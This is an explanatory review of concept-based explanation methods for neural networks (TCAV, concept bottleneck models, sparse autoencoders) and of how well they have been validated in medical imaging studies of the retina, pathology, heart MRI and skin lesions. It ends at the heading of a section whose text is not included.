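# Concept-based explanation in medical imaging, health records and other sciences: what has been validated and what remains unproven

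## How concept explanations work and what counts as validation

A concept-based explanation describes the behaviour of a trained machine-learning model in terms that people in a field already use, such as the irregular streaks dermatologists look for in a skin lesion or the eye forecasters look for in a hurricane. It states whether such a property influences the model's output, and in which direction. The older approach for image models, the saliency map, marks the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. A saliency map covers one image at a time, and the viewer still has to guess which property of the marked region matters, such as its colour or its edge.

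*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method that much later work adapts, and tried it on a model that grades diabetic eye disease. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) lists applications to breast tissue, heart scans, tropical cyclones and kidney injury. Concept explanations appeal to specialists because they can help reveal when a model does well on test data for a bad reason. For example, if rulers appear more often in photographs of malignant lesions, a model may respond to rulers, and a doctor who can test the model for the concept "ruler" has some chance of catching this. The explanation can also be wrong, and checking it requires some knowledge of how it was produced.

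### Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

Each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer, until the last one produces a score for each possible class. A layer with 2,000 activations represents each input as a point in a 2,000-dimensional space. The point's individual coordinates seldom match anything a person would name. Kim and colleagues assumed that properties people can name correspond to directions in this space, so that a photograph of a striped object lies further along a "stripes" direction than a photograph of a plain one.

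Their procedure, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), runs as follows:

1. Collect positive examples of the concept (photographs of striped things) and negative examples, usually random images. Neither set has to come from the model's training data, and for some concepts 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.
2. Run all the examples through the network and record the activations at one layer.
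3. Fit a linear classifier, which separates positives from negatives with a flat boundary. The vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the positive side and scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector (CAV), written v.
4. Take an input x of the class in question, say a zebra. Compute the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the layer's activations, that is, how fast the score rises as each activation increases. Multiply the gradient by v, coordinate by coordinate, and add up: S(x) = gradient · v. This sensitivity is the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activations move in the stripes direction.
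5. Do the same for every zebra image. The TCAV score is the share of them with S(x) above 0.
6. Repeat the exercise with fresh random negatives, and compare the result with scores from vectors that stand for no concept at all.

A layer with only two activations is enough to show the arithmetic. Let v = (0.6, 0.8), and take five inputs of the class:

| Input | Gradient | Products | S(x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
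| 1 | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.24 − 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 2 | (0.1, −0.3) | 0.06 − 0.24 | −0.18 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.30 + 0.08 | 0.38 |
| 4 | (−0.2, 0.2) | −0.12 + 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 5 | (−0.5, 0.3) | −0.30 + 0.24 | −0.06 |

Three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/5 = 0.6.

The score is the fraction of inputs with a positive sensitivity, regardless of how large each sensitivity is. Input 3 is almost ten times as sensitive as input 4, but each counts once. If the sensitivity of 0.38 shrank to 0.001, the score would still be 0.6. A score of 0.9 therefore means that the concept pushes the class score up for nine inputs in ten, possibly by a trivial amount. Scores near 1 indicate a mostly positive influence, scores near 0.5 no consistent influence, and scores near 0 a mostly negative one. However, *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sensitivity of exactly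 zero counts the same as a negative one, so a concept to which the model is not sensitive at all can also score 0.

Votes close to zero also change sign easily. Turning v by about seven degrees, to (0.50, 0.87), changes the sign of input 5's vote and raises the score from 0.6 to 0.8.

Concept vectors are compared with random ones because a classifier trained to separate two random sets of images still produces a boundary, a vector and a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues typically trained 500 CAVs for a concept, each against a different random batch of images, and kept the concept only if a t-test showed that the mean score differed from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) uses the scores of CAVs fitted to random images as the baseline. With hundreds of runs, even a mean of 0.53 may well differ significantly from 0.5, so a significant result is evidence that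 the effect is consistent, but not that it is large.

### Concept bottleneck models and sparse autoencoders

Whereas TCAV examines a model that has already been trained, a concept bottleneck model has the concepts built in. In the design presented in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), one part of the network, g, predicts named concepts from the input (for a knee X-ray, "bone spur" or "joint space narrowing"), and a second part, f, computes the answer from those predictions alone, so ŷ = f(g(x)). Training requires concept labels as well as answers. The designer can train f on the true concept labels (independent training), train g first and then f on g's predictions (sequential), or train both together on a weighted sum of the two errors (joint). A radiologist who disagrees with the model about the bone spur can intervene by overwriting that value, and f then recomputes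 the grade. When f takes raw scores rather than yes-or-no values, the usual practice is to set the score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its observed range, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). An intervention shows how the model's grade depends on a concept, not whether that concept causes disease in the knee. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany severe arthritis without causing it; a bottleneck model can still base its grade on swelling, and overwriting "swelling" will then change the grade. Interpreting an intervention this way also requires the predicted values to represent only the concepts they are labeled with. Leakage, in which the values carry further information about the answer, breaks that condition.

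A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts with no concepts at all. It is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a combination of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary that it learns. In the TopK version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to GPT-4, the computation for an activation vector a is

z = TopK(W_enc (a − b))

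â = W_dec z + b

The matrix W_enc turns the activations, minus a learned offset b, into one number per feature. TopK keeps the k largest of these and sets the others to zero. W_dec, whose columns are the feature directions, then rebuilds the activations from what remains. Training minimises the squared error ‖a − â‖². For example, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, rewrote 512 activations of a small language model using a dictionary of 8,192 features, with 64 active at a time in their sparsest setting. Training uses no labels, so a person or another model describes each feature afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it. Gao and colleagues warn that this can produce an "illusion" of interpretability. Their example is a feature that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the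 word stop" is far too broad for this feature but still scores highly on a common automated test.

### Five questions for any application

Some published applications offer a classifier's accuracy as validation, and others a doctor's remark that the result makes sense. These are answers to different questions. Five are worth asking of every case:

1. Does the model encode the concept? The evidence is a classifier that reads the concept from activations better than chance, on held-out inputs that played no part in fitting it.
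2. Does the direction deserve its name? It should respond to the concept when the concept's usual surroundings are missing, and stay quiet when only the surroundings are there.
3. Does the model use the concept? Changing the concept should change the output, and by more than an equally large change to something else.
4. Does the result repeat with other random seeds (the starting values for the random parts of training), other layers and other concept examples?
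5. Does it help anyone? That takes a comparison of people with and without the explanation, or a measured outcome such as fewer errors.

Encoding is the easiest to establish, provided that accuracy is measured on held-out data. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any hundred examples. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted classifiers for 148 everyday concepts in a standard image network. All of them separated their training examples perfectly, but they averaged 81% on held-out images, where guessing would score 50%. Low held-out accuracy is harder to interpret, because the information may be absent or may be present in a form that no flat boundary can isolate.

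The same experiment shows that 81% accuracy is weak evidence that a classifier detects the concept it is named after. For "horse", Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues gathered images without a horse that the classifier had wrongly flagged as horses, and trained a second classifier with those mistakes as its positive examples. Classifiers built this way had no instance of the concept in their training data, but still detected it with 74% accuracy on average. Their directions also resembled those of the ordinary classifiers, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62 (identical directions have 1, perpendicular ones 0). For comparison, the similarity between "sink" and "toilet" was 0.44. Much of what an ordinary concept classifier detects is probably context that tends to appear with the concept. Better tests use these misleading images, or check whether the response falls on the part of the image that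 the concept occupies. A direction may also respond to a different concept (entanglement), or to the named concept only in one part of the image (spatial dependence).

For SAE features, the equivalent check is a random baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with one component fixed at, or close to, its random starting values. These scored 0.87 on an automated measure of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and did as well at targeted editing of the model's output (0.73 against 0.72). One of the baselines is not entirely random, because it allows a fair amount of learning: its directions can move until their cosine similarity with the starting point falls to 0.8. Even so, a high interpretability score without a baseline is weak evidence for a feature's name. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do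 Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a related result, that the metrics fail to separate trained language models from ones whose own weights are random.

Even if the concept is encoded in the model and correctly named, the model may not use it. Activations can hold what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information from earlier processing, which no later computation uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites similar work on the human visual system, in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it.

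*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model uses the features from which a classifier can read truth. The model answered "True" or "False" to factual statements, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) broke the classifier's direction in the model's activations into features. Some of these features also had a strong effect on the model's answer, by a gradient measure, while others mattered only to the classifier. Removing the shared features flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for an equal number of classifier-only features and 1% for random features. The contrast was smaller in repeat runs over five random resamplings, at 10.5% against 5.9%, though the order held each time. The random features served as a control, helping to separate the effect of removing the concept from the effect of tampering with the network in general.

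Conversely, a concept that appears poorly encoded at some layer may still affect a model's predictions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions with others changed the predictions, although classifiers recovered little about the count there. In the last layer, a classifier could read the count from the activations at those positions, but replacing them left the predictions unchanged.

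Where does this leave the TCAV score? Schnoor and colleagues present the sensitivities as the answer to whether a model uses a concept, and that seems generous. A gradient estimates the effect of a tiny step along v, and v may stand for more than its label. Yeh and colleagues imagine a model that depends only on whether an animal is black or white, together with data in which 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. The "cat" direction will lie close to the "white" direction, so "cat" gets a high TCAV score although the model is indifferent to cats. Nicolson and colleagues produced the same error with the colour red in a network trained on artificial shapes. The remedy is to change the concept itself. The causal concept effect that Yeh and colleagues describe is the model's average output with the concept put into the input, minus the average output with it taken out:

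E[f(x | do(c = 1))] − E[f(x | do(c = 0))]

A person or a generative model can repaint a cat in a picture. Changing the ventricle in a patient's scan is harder, which is one reason medical studies often rely on gradients alone and don't also test edited images.

Even a concept that the model really uses may explain little of its behavior. Yeh and colleagues therefore add a completeness score, which measures how much of the model's accuracy can be recovered from the concept values alone. Random guessing scores 0 and the full model scores 1. Their extreme example is a model that outputs whether an odd number of its inputs are switched on. Completeness is 1 when every input is included as a concept, but falls to 0 if even one is left out, although each remaining concept still affects the output.

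TCAV scores can also vary between runs. According to Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, the same model and concept may give a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next because the random negatives differ. They proved that under mild conditions the variance of the CAV itself shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number N of random examples grows. The variance of the TCAV score often levels off instead, because inputs with sensitivity near zero keep switching sign however exact v becomes, as input 5 did in the table. Wenkmann and Garreau advise averaging many runs of modest size. Schnoor and colleagues instead recommend using all the examples for one good CAV and replacing the yes-or-no vote with a graded one, in which a sensitivity near zero counts as about half. Either way, a single TCAV score from a single run deserves little trust. Averaging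 at one layer also doesn't account for the choice of layer, since scores from neighbouring layers sometimes contradict each other.

The features an SAE learns vary with the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs of 131,000 features, trained on the same part of the language model Llama 3 8B, had only 30% of their features in common. This overlap depends heavily on the settings. In the small model of Lim and colleagues, about 64% of features reappeared under both of the other seeds with k = 64, about 56% with k = 128, and 3% with k = 256, where most features had become inactive. All their runs saw the data in the same order, which probably inflates the higher numbers. The unstable features may be less important. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*,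 report that stable features carry most of the signal relevant to the model's predictions. An application that relies on one or two named features should show that they reappear under other seeds.

A result can be repeatable and still be wrong. If every set of horse pictures contains fences, every run will find the same direction, one that partly represents fences.

The fifth test is whether an explanation helps people. An explanation might pass the first four tests and still be no use to a busy clinician, or be popular despite failing them. Kim and colleagues asked 50 online workers to judge from saliency maps whether a network relied more on the picture or on a caption printed in it. The workers were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. Yeh and colleagues later wrote that users shown TCAV scores almost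 always got the answer right, but the original article describes only participants who saw saliency maps. The study is therefore evidence against saliency maps, and the benefit of concept explanations remains to be shown.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Those workers could not tell a good reading from a bad one. The literature calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrives at its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues that confusing the two is dangerous, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

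Many applied papers offer expert agreement as validation, but it is evidence of plausibility. It would also be evidence of faithfulness if experts were likely to reject unfaithful explanations, but with TCAV that is doubtful. The concepts tested are usually textbook signs of a disease, which correlate with the disease in the data. The direction that separates images with a sign from images without it therefore tends to match the direction in which the disease score rises, so the sign can get a high TCAV score even if the model doesn't use it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues add that researchers often scrutinise directions discovered by an algorithm but rarely question those for concepts they specified themselves.

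Nobody can observe faithfulness directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on proxies with different assumptions, and that the results vary across tasks and models. An intervention with a matched control is probably the best proxy for concept explanations, but it assumes that the altered activations still resemble something a real input could produce. If they do not, the output may change for that reason alone. Tiwari and colleagues guarded against this by checking that the model still gave valid answers and that removing the shared features reduced the activations' overall size by only 5.7%.

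## Retinal photographs, breast tissue and heart scans

Three studies between 2017 and 2019 were the first to apply concept activation vectors to medical models, using retinal photographs, lymph node tissue and heart scans. All three computed gradients and compared the results with medical knowledge, but none changed a medical concept and measured the effect on the diagnosis. Several later studies of pathology models, which analyze microscope images of tissue, do include interventions.

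### The first medical uses

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind diabetic patients if untreated. Kim and colleagues examined a model that grades retinal photographs from 0 (no disease) to 4 (proliferative). Doctors judge the grade from visible signs, such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) or scars from earlier laser treatment, and different signs matter at different grades. The TCAV scores for grade 4 matched medical practice, as they were high for the signs relevant to that grade and low for a sign with no diagnostic value.

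At grade 1, the mild grade, aneurysms had a relatively high score, although doctors take them as a sign of a higher grade. The model also often graded mild cases as moderate (grade 2), which Kim and colleagues considered consistent with the high aneurysm score. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

This is a reasonable hypothesis about the error, but the score doesn't establish it. A high TCAV score for grade 1 means that a step in the aneurysm direction raises the model's output for grade 1. That effect alone would push eyes with aneurysms towards grade 1, which is the opposite of the error. The error would follow only if aneurysms raised the grade 2 output by more, which the grade 1 score doesn't measure. The doctor's correction might even make the error more common, since it would lower the grade 1 output for these eyes.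 A direct test would be to paint the aneurysms out of mild cases that the model had graded as moderate, and count how many the model then graded as 1.

Kim and colleagues did run such a test, but on everyday photographs. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed in each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then removed the captions to see whether each network stayed accurate, which would show that it had been relying on the picture. The TCAV scores closely tracked this accuracy. For cucumbers, for example, both the score for the picture and the accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable. This is good evidence that TCAV can work when two concepts are easy to separate. But signs of retinopathy tend to occur together in the same eye, and the only check on the TCAV results for those signs was one doctor's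 opinion.

Many medical signs are also matters of degree. A cell nucleus has an area, and sorting nuclei into "large" and "not large" throws information away. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, therefore replaced the linear classifier with a linear regression. For each image patch j they measured the concept, c_j, recorded the activations, a_j, and found by least squares the vector v for which

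c_j ≈ v · a_j

This regression concept vector points in the direction in which the measurement grows fastest. The sensitivity is again the gradient of the output multiplied by v. To summarise the sensitivities, Graziani and colleagues proposed a relevance score, Br:

Br = R² × (μ / σ)

Here R² is the share of the measurement's variation that the regression captures, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the sensitivities. They then divide by the largest absolute value among the concepts, so the strongest concept always gets 1 or −1. They introduced Br because TCAV scores don't reflect the size of the sensitivities, but Br mostly doesn't either. With R² = 0.5, a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.04, the score before rescaling is 0.25. If every sensitivity were ten times smaller, the mean and standard deviation would be too, so the score would still be 0.25. Br is higher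 for more consistent effects, which is useful, but it can't show that they are large.

The network classified patches of lymph node tissue as tumour or not, to detect breast cancer that had spread. Trained on more than 40,000 patches, it reached 92.4% accuracy. The concepts came from the Nottingham system, which pathologists use to grade breast cancer, partly by how irregular the nuclei look. Graziani and colleagues measured the area, shape and three standard texture statistics of the nuclei in 300 patches of breast tissue from another dataset.

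Two texture statistics stood out. "Contrast", which is high when neighbouring pixels differ sharply in brightness, had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25. "Correlation", which is high when a pixel's brightness is predictable from its neighbours, pushed the output away from tumour, with a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1. The regression for the Euler coefficient, a measure of shape, was so unstable that its vectors may have been random directions. Br was the better measure here because it was practically zero and not significant (p = 1.0), whereas the TCAV score had a p-value of 0.01.

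Graziani and colleagues judged these results by significance tests over 30 repetitions and by their agreement with the Nottingham system, in which unusually dark nuclei are a warning sign. They also noted that the scores mirror the correlations between each measurement and the network's output, the largest being 0.41 for contrast. This match offers only limited support, because such a correlation can by itself tilt the contrast vector towards tumour. A direction learned from breast tissue also may not represent the same property in lymph nodes.

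The heart study went a step further, because its model could draw what a concept direction looked like. Clough, Oksuz and colleagues (2019), in *Global and Local Interpretability for Cardiac MRI Classification*, trained a network to detect coronary artery disease in volunteers from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The input was a sequence of 50 outlines of the heart's chambers and muscle, covering one heartbeat. An encoder compressed each frame to 128 numbers, a classifier predicted disease from these, and a decoder could turn them back into outlines. On test data the classifier's AUC was 0.78. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it; guessing gives 0.5.)

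The concepts were measurements that cardiologists already use, most of them taken from the curve of the left ventricle's volume over time. The ejection fraction, for instance, is the share of the blood that the ventricle pumps out with each beat. For each concept, Clough and colleagues took the 1,000 people with the highest and the 1,000 with the lowest values from a separate group of 5,000, and computed sensitivities for the 500 people in the test set:

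| Concept | Share with positive sensitivity | Mean sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low peak filling rate | 99.6% | 0.1560 |
| Low peak ejection rate | 88.8% | 0.0770 |
| Low ejection fraction | 78.2% | 0.0417 |
| Uneven thickening of the heart wall | 63.4% | 0.0156 |
| Low atrial peak filling rate | 58.2% | 0.0048 |

The mean for the first concept is more than thirty times the mean for the last. A strength of the design is that none of the 5,000 people had coronary disease, so the concept vectors can't simply represent the diagnosis. However, Clough and colleagues report no scores for random directions and no repeat runs.

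They moved a real patient's representation inside the model along the "low peak ejection rate" vector, decoded it, and saw the ventricle's contraction change visibly, which supports the vector's name. They did not report how the disease prediction changed. They concluded from the sensitivities that the network identifies "clinically relevant features as significant". A later study, *Interpretability of a Deep Learning Model in the Application of Cardiac MRI* (2021), applied TCAV to a network that outlines the heart's chambers, using a version that also searches for the concepts.

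### Why a cardiologist's approval is not enough

If people with thick heart walls also tend to have ventricles that fill slowly, a classifier that responds only to wall thickness could still give "low peak filling rate" a high score. A cardiologist would approve of this explanation whether or not the classifier uses filling rate, because slow filling is a sensible reason to suspect heart disease.

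To rule this out, researchers have to slow the filling without changing the wall and check whether the model's output changes. In the heart study, the decoded images could show whether a step along the vector had also changed the wall. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review, calls concept-based explanations "directly auditable by clinicians". Clinicians can check whether an explanation makes medical sense, but they need an experiment on the model to determine whether it is faithful.

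### Removing features from pathology models

Since the lymph node study, many pathology systems have been built on foundation models, which are large networks trained without labels on millions of tissue patches. The foundation model turns each patch into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a smaller model makes the diagnosis from the embeddings. Sparse autoencoders fit this setup well because a researcher can switch off a feature before the embedding reaches the smaller model.

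Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (2026), did this with a system called PICASSO. They trained an SAE with 40,960 features, 30 of them active at a time, on more than 120 million patches from 32 types of cancer. One of their test cases was a detector of breast cancer in lymph nodes, trained on part of the same data that Graziani and colleagues had used. They ranked the features with a gradient-based method and switched them off in order, starting with the highest-ranked. Switching off the top five changed the detector's output from "tumour" to "normal" in over 80% of 1,000 patches.

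So the detector does depend on a handful of features, which a gradient alone could not have shown. The control is harder to assess because it switched features off in random order. If that order covered the whole dictionary, nearly all the features it switched off would already have been at zero. The feature names are also less precise than the ranking. Pathologists identified the top feature as cancer cells, but the second responds to a mixture of cancer cells and lymphocytes (a type of immune cell), so switching it off removes both.

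Their second experiment is more convincing because they knew the right answer beforehand. They trained a tumour classifier on data in which tissue folds, an accident of slide preparation, were correlated with normal samples, then tested it on data in which folds were correlated with tumours. The classifier caught 99.0% of tumours on data with the original bias, but only 61.2% on data with the reversed bias. Switching off five features for tissue folds, without retraining, raised the latter figure to 95.0%. This shows that the classifier used the folds and that the features captured them. However, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues report only the share of tumours caught, which would also rise if the change made the classifier call everything a tumour. Ruling this out requires the share of normal samples it still classified correctly.

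Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues also applied PICASSO to a model that predicts mutations of the gene EGFR from lung tumours. Two of the model's most influential features corresponded to "hobnailing", in which cells bulge into the space inside a gland. They describe this as a previously unrecognised marker of the mutation, so no pathologist could have approved the explanation in advance. The correlations with mutation status across 530 patients were modest, at 0.19 and 0.33, and they say the finding needs validation in independent groups of patients.

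The best-controlled removal test concerns prostate cancer. Pathologists assign tumour regions to Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5 by the architecture of their glands. Cribriform glands, which look like a sieve, belong to pattern 4. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, trained an SAE on biopsies, then continued training it on 812 tissue samples in which three pathologists had each outlined such structures. The continued training tied 69 of the SAE's 2,048 features to six named structures. A separate network predicts the patterns from all 2,048 features.

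Setting the named features of a pattern to zero eliminated between 49% and 98% of the predictions of that pattern. Zafeiriou and colleagues also removed 20 random sets of unnamed features, matched in number and activity, and the named set had the largest effect every time. By chance, a given set would come first about once in 21 tries. Matching for activity avoids the problem with the PICASSO control, but most unnamed features probably have little to do with grade, which makes them a weak comparison. Also, since cribriform glands are pattern 4 by definition, a feature that responded to anything typical of pattern 4 could be named for them and pass the removal test. A stricter control would use unnamed features that predict the pattern equally well.

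Zafeiriou and colleagues also have unusually good evidence that their features' names are accurate. Without retraining, the cribriform features detected cribriform glands in biopsies from another hospital with an AUC of 0.849. Accuracy held up for five of the six structures across repeat runs, some of which used a freshly trained SAE. These results come from a system whose makers built the names in, so they don't show that equally reliable features could be found afterwards in an existing model.

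Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, removed features for a different purpose. They had images of the same prostate tissue from two acquisition set-ups, so any feature that differed between the two had to reflect the equipment or preparation rather than the disease. Masking these features before training a model to predict relapse improved its performance across set-ups. This is evidence that masking helps, but it doesn't show what an existing relapse model relies on, because this model was trained without the masked features.

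### Checking names against gene activity

Pathologists can disagree about what a feature shows. In *Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology* (2026), four pathologists labelled images generated to show what a foundation model had learned, and their labels varied more for cancers that look alike. Gene activity offers a reference that doesn't depend on visual judgement. *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models* (Vilars, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) uses tissue sections on which a laboratory technique had recorded the position of individual gene transcripts. For each of 52 cell types, it tests whether any group of SAE features is active where that cell type's marker genes are active, but not where other cell types' markers are. The score is the correlation with the markers, minus a penalty for tracking other cell types.

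The average correlation for the best-matching group was 0.299 to 0.371 for the eight pathology models and 0.214 to 0.232 for the three models trained on ordinary photographs. Every pathology model scored above all three of the others with each of five random seeds. The matches are still loose, and a regression trained directly on the gene data reached 0.33 to 0.54. For mast cells and one type of natural killer cell, the pathology models' features barely correlated with the markers.

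Studies conflict on whether models trained on ordinary photographs have features that track immune cells. *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model* (2025) reported features that track the number of lymphocytes and plasma cells in a pathology model, but found none in a model trained on ordinary photographs. Vilars and colleagues found that features from ordinary-photograph models tracked B cells and T cells, the main kinds of lymphocyte, about as well as features from pathology models did. The two studies used different models and different measures (cell counts and gene activity), which may explain the difference. Neither study switched off a feature to see whether a diagnosis changed.

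*Exploring the Latent Structure of AMD Severity Using Retinal Foundation Models* (2026) found that some dimensions of a foundation model's embeddings are associated with particular signs of macular degeneration, such as drusen (deposits under the retina), which is evidence that the embeddings encode those signs. Tools for intervention may be coming. *Evaluation of Clinically Steerable Retinal Image Generation from Foundation Model Latent Spaces* (2026) evaluates image generators built on four retinal models. If such a generator could add or remove aneurysms without changing the rest of the eye, researchers could test the explanation that Kim and colleagues offered for the mild grade.

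## Skin lesion classifiers and the melanoma re-analysis

Dermatologists diagnose melanoma partly by looking for named signs, and public image collections record which lesions show them. This makes skin lesions a convenient subject for concept explanations. An unusually careful re-analysis in this area found that although the scores looked medically sensible, the concept vectors did not represent the concepts they were named after.

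### The dermatologists' criteria

The images come from dermoscopy, in which a doctor examines the skin through a lit magnifier. A standard scheme, the seven-point checklist, scores seven structures:

| Structure | What it looks like | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pigment network | A grid of connected brown lines | Even grid: harmless mole. Uneven grid: possible melanoma |
| Streaks | Lines radiating from the lesion | Regular: harmless. Irregular: possible melanoma |
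| Dots and globules | Small round spots of pigment | Regular: harmless. Irregular: possible melanoma |
| Vascular structures | Visible blood vessels | An irregular pattern is a major warning sign |
| Pigmentation | Patches of darker colour | Irregular patches are a minor warning sign |
| Regression structures | Fine grey-blue dots, or areas whiter than the surrounding skin | Melanoma |
| Blue-whitish veil | A structureless blue patch under a white haze | Melanoma |

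The derm7pt dataset contains 1,011 lesions with expert labels for these structures. The first five can be regular, irregular or absent (for some, dermatologists say "typical" and "atypical"), and the last two are present or absent. This gives twelve concepts, not counting absence. The labels depend partly on judgement, and doctors often disagree about them.

### Two early studies

Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, applied TCAV to a network that sorts lesions into melanoma, ordinary moles and seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. At one layer, they fitted 20 CAVs per concept and compared their scores with those of 50 CAVs fitted to randomly labelled images. Every concept classifier beat the random baseline on held-out images from derm7pt, but many were close to the baseline on PH2, which has only 200 lesions.

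The TCAV scores matched textbook descriptions of moles and melanomas. Uniform pigment networks, regular streaks and regular dots pushed the output towards "mole", while their irregular counterparts, regression structures and blue-whitish veil pushed it towards "melanoma". Lucieri and colleagues concluded that the network "makes use of disease-related concepts in the correct way", but they did not test this by altering images.

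The scores for seborrheic keratosis give some reason for doubt. They resembled the scores for melanoma, except that pigment networks in general had a negative influence. Lucieri and colleagues explained the resemblance by citing a study that found dots, blue-grey areas and network-like structures in seborrheic keratosis. But they had fitted the concept vectors using only moles and melanomas, so the "irregular streaks" vector could partly represent "does not look like an ordinary mole". If so, it would have a positive influence on both melanoma and seborrheic keratosis and a negative one on moles, which is what they found.

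Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023) focused more on confounders in *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*. They cite an earlier finding that a model can reach an AUC of 73% on common skin datasets even when the lesion is fully covered. They clustered saliency maps from a network trained on ISIC, the largest public archive of dermoscopic images, and found five suspected confounders: dark corners (from the instrument's round aperture), dark borders, rulers, hair and air pockets.

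They then built training sets in which every image of one class had one of these artifacts, and test sets without that pattern. In one training set, every melanoma image had dark corners. An ordinary network trained on it recognised only 23.48% of the melanomas in the test set.

Their remedy used concept vectors for the twelve medical concepts and the five artifacts, each fitted to 70 positive and 70 negative images. They converted the network's activations into 17 concept scores and trained a new final stage to diagnose from those scores. To make the diagnosis ignore dark corners, they added a training penalty that kept the gradient of the output with respect to the "dark corners" score close to zero. The share of melanomas recognised rose to 84.95%, and accuracy over both classes rose from 60.86% to 83.16%. Without the penalty, accuracy was 59.40%, so the improvement came from the penalty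 rather than the conversion to concept scores. The gain was much smaller for some other artifacts, such as air pockets, where overall accuracy rose only from 60.58% to 62.17%.

This is good evidence that the original network used dark corners and that the vector captured them. It is much weaker evidence about the medical concepts that the corrected model uses instead. The concept classifiers were 100% accurate for the five artifacts, but only 62.5% to 77.5% accurate for the medical concepts. The medical scores evidently contain information about melanoma, but they may not measure the concepts they are named after.

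### Three ways a concept vector can mislead

Nicolson and colleagues chose the study by Yan and colleagues to show what can go wrong with concept vectors. They looked for three properties.

Layer inconsistency means that vectors for the same concept in two layers do not do the same thing. Let f be the part of the network that turns the activations a₁ of an earlier layer into those of a later one. The vectors v₁ and v₂ are consistent if, for every input,

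f(a₁ + v₁) = f(a₁) + v₂

Adding v₁ to the activations in the earlier layer must always add v₂ to those in the later one. Nicolson and colleagues proved that this is possible only if f is a linear function plus one that repeats with period v₁, a form that a trained network is very unlikely to have. For example, many networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative activations with zero. Suppose there is a single activation and v₁ = 2. If the activation is 1, it rises to 3, and the value after ReLU rises by 2. If the activation is −1, it rises to 1, but the value after ReLU rises by only 1, from 0 to 1, so no single v₂ fits both cases.

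TCAV scores at different layers measure sensitivity to somewhat different things, and they can conflict. Nicolson and colleagues checked 96 pairs of a concept and a class in a network trained on everyday photographs. In about 14% of the pairs, the scores from at least a quarter of the layers differed from the rest on whether the concept's influence was positive or negative.

A concept vector is entangled if it also responds to another concept. The vector v for "red" is entangled with "triangle" if v · a is higher for images with triangles than for images without them. A practical check is to compute the cosine similarity between vectors and see whether it fits what the concepts mean. Vectors for opposite concepts, for example, should not be close together.

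Spatial dependence means that a vector represents the concept in one part of the image, such as "stripes on the left". Convolutional networks keep their activations in a grid that roughly follows the layout of the picture, so each cell has its own portion of the CAV. Nicolson and colleagues computed the length of each portion. Regions where the portions are much longer contribute more to the TCAV score. This can be desirable, since a vector for dark corners should concentrate on the corners.

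### The melanoma re-analysis

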